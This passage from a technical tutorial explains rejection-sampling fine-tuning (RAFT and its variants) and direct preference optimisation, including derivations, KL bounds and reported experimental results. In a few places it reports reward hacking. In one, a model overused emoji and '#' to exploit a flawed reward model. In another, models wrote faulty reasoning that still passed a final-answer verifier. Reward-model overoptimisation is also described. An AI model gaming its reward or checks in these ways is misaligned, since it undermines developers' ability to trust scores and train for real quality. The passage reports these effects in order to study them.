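where *r* is the raw score, *p*_now is the probability that the current model gives the answer, and *p*_start is the probability that the model gave it before the first round. Suppose β is 0.1 and one answer has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start. It loses 0.1 × log 20 = 0.30, so with a raw score of 2.1 it now ranks below an answer that scored 1.9 and has not changed in probability. In the first round the two models are identical, and the penalty does nothing.

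In the experiments with *K* = 8, a penalty of β = 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03. Perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, hardly changed. The penalty also requires running both models over every sampled answer, so it seems reasonable to leave it out unless there is a specific limit on how far the model may drift.

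### What picking the best of K can gain

Suppose that no two answers to a prompt get the same score, and let *u* be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer *y*. For a randomly sampled answer, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *K* answers has a *u* below some value *t* only if all *K* do, which happens with probability *t*^*K*. Differentiating gives the distribution of the winners:

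$$\pi_K(y\mid x) = K\,u^{K-1}\,\pi(y\mid x)$$

With *K* = 8, the very best answers become eight times as likely as before, while a median answer becomes only 8 × 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.06 times as likely. So most of the effect comes from avoiding mediocre and bad answers.

The KL divergence between the winners and the model is the average of log(*K u*^(*K*−1)) over the winners. The average of log *u* over the winners is −1/*K*, so

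$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_K \,\|\, \pi) = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

That is 1.2 nats for *K* = 8 and 2.5 for *K* = 32 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers had used it as if it were always exact. The bound is close to the true divergence when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with long replies. But if a prompt has two possible answers, each with 50 per cent probability, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large *K* is. The formula therefore overstates the drift for prompts like "What is the capital of France?", which have few likely answers.

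The gain in reward has a similar limit. If all rewards lie in a range of width *B*, Dong and colleagues' bound on the increase in mean reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_K}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log K}$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a version of this bound for rewards without fixed limits. If the reward distribution has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ√(2 KL). No method of changing the model, including PPO, can exceed this limit for a given amount of drift.

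The table applies these results to normally distributed rewards and shows the gains in standard deviations. The last column shows Beirami and colleagues' upper limit, *K*/(*K* + 1), on how often the best of *K* answers can beat a single answer, as judged by the scorer that picked it.

| *K* | KL at most | Gain at most | Actual gain | Win rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 1.42 | 89% |
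| 32 | 2.50 | 2.23 | 2.07 | 97% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.44 | 3.25 | 99.9% |

Eight samples give a gain of 1.42. Increasing the number to 32 adds only 0.65, and increasing it again to 1,024 adds 1.18. These are gains in the score, and quality improves less. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the gain in true reward is also limited by the square root of the KL divergence, and Mroueh shows that it shrinks further when the reward model overrates the selected answers.

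### Why several rounds beat one very large K

Dong and colleagues repeat the loop because √(log *K*) grows slowly with *K*. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training models to imitate best-of-N sampling, quantifies the advantage of repetition. Suppose one round with *K* = 8 taught the model to write answers exactly as good as its previous best of eight. The best of eight answers from the new model would then be as good as the best of 64 from the old one, because each new answer would already match the best of eight old ones. Two rounds would therefore match the best of 64 with 16 samples per prompt, and three rounds would match the best of 512 with 24.

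Real training falls well short of this. In Dong and colleagues' experiment at a temperature of 0.85, the best of eight answers from the SFT model before RAFT had a mean reward of 2.91. After the full RAFT run with *K* = 8, the trained model's single answers averaged 2.18 on test prompts. Differences in prompts and sampling settings may explain part of the gap, but the trained model evidently did not come close to the best of 64, let alone 512. Where there is enough time and compute to generate and score eight answers per request, plain best-of-8 sampling from the SFT model is worth comparing with the trained model.

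The SFT loss may be one reason for the shortfall. It makes the model spread its probability over all the winning answers, and it penalises bad answers only indirectly. Sessa and colleagues trained a small summarisation model to imitate the best of eight answers. Training on the winning answers alone raised the reward less than adding a second loss term, which scores the model's own new answers by how they rank among the old model's.

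Repeating the loop doesn't avoid the risks of a large *K*. If the model learned each round's winners perfectly, three rounds with *K* = 8 would move it as far as one round with *K* = 512, up to 5.2 nats. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-*K* sampling is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective from the first section when the reward is replaced by (approximately) the logarithm of *u* and β by 1/(*K* − 1). So β is 1/7 at *K* = 8 and 1/31 at *K* = 32, and every extra round weakens the penalty in the same way. By this formula, the penalty vanishes as *K* grows, and the winners converge on the single answer with the highest score. This contradicts Krishnamurthy, who writes that the winners' distribution approaches the optimum of the usual objective at a fixed penalty.

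Repeating the rounds has another benefit that the formulas don't include. Best-of-*K* can only choose among answers the model already writes, but an updated model may write answers that its predecessor almost never did, which matters most for hard prompts.

### When a verifier does the scoring

If the verifier returns only pass or fail, step 2 keeps the answers that pass, so a prompt with pass rate *p* yields at least one training example with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

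An instruction may set several constraints, such as a reply of under 100 words, in three paragraphs, with no commas. If the model meets all of them 20 per cent of the time, at least one of eight answers will do so 83 per cent of the time. If it succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 8 per cent, and raising it to 83 per cent would take 178 answers.

The resulting training set favours easy prompts, so training mostly reinforces what the model can already do. With 500 prompts at a 20 per cent pass rate and 500 at 1 per cent, keeping one passing answer for each prompt leaves about 416 examples from the easier half and 39 from the harder half. Keeping every passing answer gives about 800 and 40, so under 5 per cent of the training data comes from the harder half.

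A larger *K* produces passing answers for some of the hard prompts, and so does another round of training. If training on the easier prompts raises the pass rate on a hard prompt from 1 to 3 per cent, the chance of getting at least one passing answer to it in the next round rises from 8 to 22 per cent. Prompts whose pass rate stays near zero need another approach, such as fewer constraints or an answer from a stronger model.

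Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, treat this bias as the main weakness of giving every prompt the same *K*. They work on mathematics problems, where the verifier checks only the final answer and the reasoning is a hidden variable. Sampling solutions and keeping those that reach the right answer approximates the distribution of reasoning that leads to it. Fine-tuning on these solutions raises a lower bound on the probability of the right answer. Together, these steps form what statisticians call the expectation–maximisation algorithm. The derivation gives every prompt equal weight, whereas keeping all passing solutions gives more weight to easy prompts. The simplest correction is to average the loss over each prompt's passing solutions before averaging over prompts.

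GVM-RAFT also changes how many samples each prompt gets. It first draws a few answers per prompt to estimate the pass rate *p* and the size *G* of the gradient from the passing answers. It then divides the remaining samples among the prompts roughly in proportion to *G*/√*p*. For equal gradients, a prompt with a 1 per cent pass rate gets about 4.5 times as many samples as one with 20 per cent. An extra term cuts the allocation when *p* is close to zero, since the problem may be too hard for the model or its reference answer may be wrong.

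On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 36.4 to 39.6 per cent. On the 7-billion-parameter version, it made almost no difference to final accuracy (49.1 per cent with or without it). Yao and colleagues also report that training converged two to four times faster on the smaller model, but they count update steps, which leaves out the time for the extra sampling.

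A common mistake in implementing RAFT with a verifier is to select the highest-scoring answer without checking that it passed. When all eight answers fail, they tie for the highest score, and the program trains the model on one of the failures. The code has to drop such prompts explicitly. The same problem is harder to notice with a reward model, because there is a highest score even when every answer is bad.

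### The original experiment

In 2023, Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of dialogues with human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They first ran SFT on the preferred answers in 112,000 training pairs, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which picked the preferred answer in 75 per cent of held-out pairs. RAFT and PPO both started from the SFT model and used this reward model.

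| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B before tuning | −0.44 | 4.78 |
| After SFT | 0.77 | 3.78 |
| SFT, then PPO with β = 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| SFT, then PPO with β = 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 |
| SFT, then RAFT with *K* = 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 |

Perplexity is measured on preferred answers from the dataset, and lower is better. Both methods made the model somewhat worse at predicting these answers, RAFT less so. The paper mainly compares RAFT's reward of 2.29 with PPO's 2.08. The PPO run with the weaker penalty comes closer to 2.29 but has a higher perplexity. Its reward is slightly above the 2.14 that RAFT reached with *K* = 8 at the same temperature.

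RAFT took 5 hours with *K* = 8 and 7 hours with *K* = 32, compared with 8.7 hours for the fastest PPO run. Each round with *K* = 32 produced four times as many answers, but training took only 2 hours longer because the model converged in 10 to 12 rounds instead of 15 to 18. The comparison with PPO is less direct because Dong and colleagues trained PPO with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights, to fit it into memory, while RAFT updated the whole model. This difference could explain some of PPO's lower reward.

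The main reward result comes from the same reward model that chose RAFT's training data, so it shows that RAFT is good at raising this model's score, but not that the answers improved. Both RAFT and PPO scored above the dataset's own preferred answers, which averaged 1.87, but the reward model misjudges a quarter of pairs, so its scores are weak evidence that the RAFT and PPO answers were better.

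The comparisons by GPT-4 and by seven human evaluators are more informative. Each covered 100 prompts:

| RAFT with *K* = 32 against | GPT-4: win, lose, tie | People: win, lose, tie |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with β = 0.1 | 65, 32, 3 | 66, 14, 20 |
| PPO with β = 0.05 | 69, 28, 3 | 44, 32, 24 |
| RAFT with *K* = 8 | 48, 37, 15 | 40, 24, 36 |

People clearly preferred RAFT to the PPO run with the stronger penalty. Against the other PPO run, RAFT had 44 wins and 32 losses, a difference that chance could easily produce, although the gap was large in GPT-4's judgements. Length may also have influenced the judges, since RAFT's answers were on average 22 per cent longer than those of the first PPO model. The human results support the claim that RAFT did at least as well as PPO here, but they don't show how it would do on current models, which start from far better SFT.

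Dong and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward model is wrong. They trained with two smaller reward models and treated the 3-billion-parameter one's scores as the ground truth. At first both scores rose. Later the larger model's score fell while the training reward kept rising or levelled off, and the fall was largest with the smallest reward model, which had 124 million parameters. PPO showed the same pattern. They advise stopping early, because the decline usually began around the time the training reward flattened, so running extra rounds to confirm that the reward has converged can do harm.

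An earlier version of the researchers' reward model mistakenly gave higher scores to answers containing emoji or the # sign, and the language model soon used both throughout its answers. The researchers noticed because the selected answers had quickly become less varied, and they fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected examples before fine-tuning. RAFT has a practical advantage over PPO here because every round produces a file of training examples that someone can read before the model is trained on it.

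### Related methods

Several methods share RAFT's plan of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. One of them, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), preceded RAFT in 2022. Unlike RAFT, it samples only one answer per problem, always taking the likeliest token, and retrains from the original model each round, as Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. When the model fails a problem, STaR puts the correct answer in the prompt and asks for reasoning that leads to it. This keeps hard problems in the data, but Xiong, Yao and colleagues found in preliminary tests that models often wrote faulty reasoning and then stated the correct answer anyway. A verifier that checks only the final answer would accept these responses.

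RRHF, published at about the same time as RAFT, takes answers from various sources, such as other models and human writers. It also uses some information from the lower-ranked answers, through an added loss that applies whenever the model gives a worse answer a higher average log-probability per token than a better one.

ReST, from Google DeepMind in 2023, replaces ranking with a threshold. It samples a large dataset, fine-tunes on the answers that score above the threshold, then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on the same dataset before sampling a new one. Reusing the dataset reduces sampling, but the answers become more off-policy with each round of fine-tuning. A threshold also requires comparing scores across prompts, which RAFT's ranking avoids.

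Meta used rejection sampling for the first four versions of its Llama 2 chat model in 2023, and added PPO only for the last. It sampled answers only from its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the same top-scoring answers. In a similar but smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues had raised the reward of GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, from −1.23 to 0.21 by training it on its own best answers, and to 0.74 by training it on LLaMA-7B's. Meta also found that a model trained only on the latest round's best answers had lost some skills, such as writing rhymes, so it added the best answers from earlier rounds back into the training data.

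RAFT++, from Xiong and colleagues, keeps the selection rule but changes the loss to correct for answers becoming off-policy during a round. It uses the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the answer was sampled:

$$s_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Training then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \min\big(s_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)\;\mathbb{1}\big[y \text{ has the highest reward for } x\big]$$

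Here 𝒟 is the set of sampled answers, |*y*| is the number of tokens in an answer, and the indicator at the end is 1 for winners and 0 for other answers. The clip function forces *s*_t into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, as in PPO. Because RAFT++ only raises the probability of winners, the lower limit has no effect, and the expression reduces to the smaller of *s*_t and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.5 when sampled is pushed up until it reaches 0.6, then gets no further push until the next round of sampling. For a token that started at 0.01, the push stops at 0.012.

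Xiong and colleagues compared the two losses on mathematics problems, using a verifier to check the answers. They sampled four answers to each of 1,024 prompts per round. Average accuracy on three tests rose from 52.3 per cent with RAFT to 56.1 with RAFT++ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 25.9 to 27.6 for Llama 3.2 3B. With the ratio but no clipping, training went worse than with plain RAFT, probably because a few tokens with very large ratios dominated the updates. Raising the upper clipping limit to 1.28 also helped the Llama model late in training, when its answers would otherwise have become too similar for further sampling to find better ones.

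## Direct preference optimisation step by step

DPO learns from both winning and losing answers, whereas RAFT learns only from winning ones. In its original form, DPO needs no reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues solved the KL-penalised objective from the first section exactly, then used the solution to derive a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

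### From the objective to the loss

Take a single prompt *x* and any reward *r*. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Writing out the divergence and dividing by −β turns maximising this into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big]$$

Since *r*/β is the logarithm of e^(*r*/β), the reward can move into the denominator, which becomes π_ref(*y* | *x*) e^(*r*/β). These products don't sum to one over all answers, but dividing them by their total, *Z*(*x*), gives a probability distribution:

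$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log *Z*(*x*). The policy has no effect on *Z*(*x*), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the optimal policy.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50 per cent, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 73 per cent. This rises to 88 per cent with β = 0.5 and to more than 99.99 per cent with β = 0.1.

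For a real language model nobody can compute π\*, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens alone. PPO gets round this by sampling answers and improving the policy gradually. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

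This still contains *Z*(*x*). But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and *Z*(*x*) is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big)$$

What remains is easy to compute: the probabilities that two models give to two answers. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of π\* and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

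$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss from the second section, with the reward model's score replaced by β log(π_θ/π_ref), which researchers call the implicit reward. The margin, *m*, is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.

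### What one update does

The slope of −log σ(*m*) is −σ(−*m*), and the reference model is frozen, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down. The weight σ(−*m*) is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong order, which means that pairs it ranks wrongly count most. (The paper's appendix swaps the two answers in its derivation, so anyone checking code should use the gradient in the main text.)

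In this example, β = 0.1. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0, the loss is log 2 = 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. If training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 5, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.5. The margin is then 0.7, the loss falls to 0.403 and the weight falls to 0.33. If training instead lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and raises the rejected answer's by 2, the margin is −0.7, the loss rises to 1.10 and the weight rises to 0.67.

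The loss would also be 0.403 if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected one's by 8. Such falls are common, and the next section discusses them.

β determines how far apart the two answers must move before the push fades. The weight drops to 0.05 when the margin reaches 2.94. At β = 0.1 that takes a gap of 29 nats between the two changes in log-probability, but at β = 0.5 only 6. A gap of 29 nats is less extreme than it sounds, because each log-probability is a sum over tokens. Spread over two answers of 200 tokens, it is 0.07 nats per token.

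The weight reduces the push on a pair of answers once the model has their order right. Without it, training keeps pushing down the rejected answer's log-probability, which can fall without limit. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the chosen answer's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's without the weight, and in summarisation the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over.

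An answer may appear in several pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, proved for a simplified model that a small training step raises an answer's probability if it is preferred more often than the current margins predict, and lowers it if it is preferred less often. In this model, the probability of an answer that appears in no pair doesn't change. In real networks, it can. When the researchers trained on one pair for one step, an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely.

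### What the derivation takes for granted

The algebra is exact, but real data only roughly meet its conditions. One condition is that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a single reward behind every label. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption ignores differences between annotators and skews the model towards the majority. If 60 per cent of people want short answers and 40 per cent want long ones, DPO trains the model as if everyone mildly preferred short answers.

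The reference model must also give every answer some probability. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under this condition, a policy can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt, so replacing the reward model with the policy loses no generality. But the proof allows the policy to be any distribution, whereas a network can't change the probability of one answer without affecting others.

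The condition that matters most in practice is coverage. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset compares only A with B. With β = 1, a reference model that rates A and B equally, and 75 per cent of labels for A, the loss is lowest when A is three times as likely as B. A policy that gives the three answers 60, 20 and 20 per cent achieves this, and so does one that gives them 6, 2 and 92 per cent, even if C is nonsense. The original objective would penalise the second policy for drifting so far from the reference model, but the DPO loss does not include C's probability. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that the loss places almost no constraint on answers outside the dataset.

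Finally, the labels need to contain some disagreement. With only one label per pair, the DPO loss has no minimum at any value of β, for the same reason that a reward model's scores can move apart without limit. In that case, β slows the drift from the reference model but doesn't limit it, so how far the model drifts depends largely on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

### Running DPO

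DPO starts from an SFT model and keeps a frozen copy as the reference. Since the copy never changes, one can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset once and then unload the model. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, not their average, and leaves out the prompt tokens.

The SFT model with the highest score isn't always the best starting point for DPO. In *Research in the Wild*, slides on their experience at Ai2, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe a case where one SFT model scored lower than another but far higher than it after both had gone through DPO. With two or three candidates, it is worth giving each a short DPO run before choosing.

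Ideally, the pairs are answers from the SFT model. If they come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen answers, so that the reference model gives them a reasonable probability.

When a prompt has more than two scored answers, developers must choose which ones to pair. In the sentiment experiment described below, Rafailov and colleagues made all six possible pairs from four answers. Pairing the best with the worst is more common. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, justify this by arguing that, at the start of training, the expected gain from a pair is roughly proportional to the difference in quality between its answers. They assume that the two answers' gradients are nearly unrelated and of similar size, and they tested this only on writing in the style of particular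 users. They also warn that using the least likely answer as the rejected one often produces pairs that are too easy for the model to learn much from.

Published DPO settings are similar. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a batch of 64 pairs and β = 0.1, or 0.5 for summarisation. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used the same learning rate and β = 0.1 with smaller batches. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) also used this learning rate, with β = 0.05. Dong and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher for RAFT, and learning rates carried over from SFT are likely to be far too high for DPO. A first search could try β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, with one to three passes over the data.

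The validation loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss was usually not the one whose answers scored highest. The highest-scoring checkpoint could come as late as the second or third pass through the data. A better way to choose is to save checkpoints regularly, generate answers to held-out prompts from each, and have a judge that did not label the training data score them. With 60,000 pairs and batches of 64, one pass is about 940 steps, so saving every 200 steps gives four or five checkpoints per pass to compare.

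Small differences between runs are often noise. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO five times, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A one-point gain in a single run is therefore very weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one, a GPT-2 model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given drift from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO gained the most reward at every level of drift, beating even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

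The second task was the Reddit summarisation task of Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, which was PPO's best setting, DPO's summaries beat the human ones about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent. SFT on the chosen summaries alone gave no significant improvement over the starting model, which suggests that the rejected summaries mattered. As the temperature rose, PPO's win rate fell sharply, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of the time and PPO 26 per cent.

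The researchers then checked GPT-4's judgements against those of people, who preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. With 272 responses, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the true advantage could be small. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54 per cent of the time when prompted to consider conciseness, but only 47 per cent when prompted simply to pick the better summary. Pairs of people agreed on these comparisons 65 per cent of the time, and GPT-4's choices matched people's about as often.

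On the third task, single-turn dialogue, DPO did about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 answers. This task didn't offer a real comparison with PPO, because the only PPO model the researchers could find for it did no better than its base model.

These results showed that DPO works, and on models of that size it matched or beat the PPO of the time. They don't settle which method is better now. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, cites later studies in which carefully tuned PPO with on-policy sampling matched or beat DPO on difficult tasks.

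### Whether IPO, KTO or SimPO is better

Dozens of methods alter the DPO loss. IPO (identity preference optimisation) addresses the missing minimum. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, it replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one, which sets a target for the gap between the two answers. In Li's notation the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

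With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5 nats. The gap in the worked example above was 7 nats, which DPO would keep increasing and IPO would reduce to 5.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs only a good or bad label for each answer rather than pairs of answers, so it suits a product that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It is named after the psychologists who found that people weigh losses and gains differently, and its loss function has separate weights for good and bad answers. These weights are extra settings to tune, and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that tuning such settings is unavoidable and often takes a lot of resources.

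SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token, so that an answer's length doesn't affect its score directly, and asks the chosen answer to win by a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability averages −0.8 per token and the rejected one's averages −1.2. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the term in brackets is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the loss is 0.55. Because β multiplies an average here and a sum in DPO, a value that works well for one method usually works badly for the other.

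In a recent controlled comparison, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on school mathematics problems with DPO and 19 variants, running each method five times. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. The best, ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but this fell short of the significance threshold, which Li had made stricter to account for the 19 comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points.

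In a separate set of runs the order changed with model size:

| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

These figures are weaker evidence about well-tuned methods than they seem, because Li gave every method the same settings. SimPO's loss had β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the chosen answer would meet the target only if its tokens were on average about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's. No ordinary pair comes close to that ratio, so the loss would have kept pushing the likelihoods of the two answers apart at nearly constant strength. It's unclear why this hurt the small model and not the large one. The choice of method also mattered much less outside the training task. On harder mathematics problems, the five methods Li compared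 at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.6 points of one another.

Results differ in other comparisons. Zhang and colleagues, citing results from the paper that introduced SimPO, list IPO below DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval for both Mistral 7B (11.8 against 15.1 per cent) and Llama 3 8B (14.4 against 18.2 per cent). In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), DPO beat IPO and SimPO on one of three benchmarks, and SimPO came first on the other two.

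No variant beats DPO reliably enough to replace it as the default. KTO is a good choice when the data have no preference pairs. IPO and SimPO are worth trying once DPO is running well, provided each gets its own hyperparameter search. Better preference pairs are likely to improve the model more than a different loss function would.

### Iterative DPO

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies DPO's main limitation as its fixed dataset, which resembles the model's own answers less and less as training goes on. Iterative DPO replaces the pairs in rounds. In each round, the current model generates several answers per prompt, and a labeller, usually a reward model, scores them. The best answer becomes the chosen one and the worst the rejected one, and the model trains on these new pairs with the usual loss. Online DPO does the same at every training step. Both methods need the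 labeller throughout training, so they give up part of DPO's simplicity.

Fresh pairs help mainly with coverage. In the example with three answers, a model that had drifted to giving C 92 per cent would produce C in nearly every sample, so the next round's pairs would include it and the labeller would mark it down. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) contains a proof that, in the setting it analyses, learning only from the starting model's answers can be exponentially less efficient than on-policy DPO.

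One choice is easy to overlook. Xiong and colleagues keep the original SFT model as the reference in every round, while others, including Kim and colleagues, use the latest model. If each round reached its optimum exactly, the second policy would be

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

so resetting the reference halves the effective β after two rounds and cuts it to a third after three. Someone who resets the reference should start with a higher β or run fewer rounds.

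Improving the pairs once, before training, takes less compute. Rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) first trains a reward model on the existing pairs. It then samples answers from the SFT model and accepts each with probability e^((*r* − *r*_max)/β), where *r*_max is the highest possible reward for that prompt. The accepted answers are distributed according to the optimal policy π\*, unlike RAFT's, which are the best of *K*. The reward model then labels pairs of accepted answers, and ordinary DPO trains on those pairs.

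The drawback of RSO is that it can reject nearly all the answers it samples. If a typical answer scores 1 below the best and β is 0.1, it accepts about one in 22,000. Xiong and colleagues therefore proposed a multi-step version that approaches π\* through a series of intermediate policies. With eleven steps, each step would accept about 40 per cent.

They compared all these methods using a 3-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, provided the labels in place of human labellers. Offline DPO, which uses only a fixed dataset, had 77,000 labelled pairs. Iterative DPO had 25,000 of these and collected 52,000 new labels over three rounds, for the same total.

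| Method | Mean reward | Mean reward on prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 |

UltraRM both labelled the training pairs and produced these scores, so the table shows how well each method learned UltraRM's preferences. GPT-4, a more independent judge, preferred iterative DPO on 42 of 100 prompts and offline DPO on 13, and rated the rest as ties. Iterative DPO's answers were 9 per cent longer, which may have helped it a little.

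Multi-step RSO came close to iterative DPO without any new labels from UltraRM, using a reward model trained on the original pairs. Its answers were also no longer than offline DPO's. Its performance is surprising because a reward model trained only on those pairs can't contain more information about preferences than they do, yet training through it worked much better than training on the pairs directly.

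Zhang and colleagues started offline and iterative DPO from the same 2.8-billion-parameter SFT model and gave both the same preference pairs. The iterative version first trained a separate preference model on these pairs, starting from the same SFT model and using the same optimiser. This preference model still predicted preferences more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward. It was also better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new answers.

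This is likely because DPO's implicit reward is too flexible. It is a sum over every token and depends on the model's whole output layer, while a preference model produces a single number at the end. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the implicit reward memorised the flipped labels, but the separate preference model could not.

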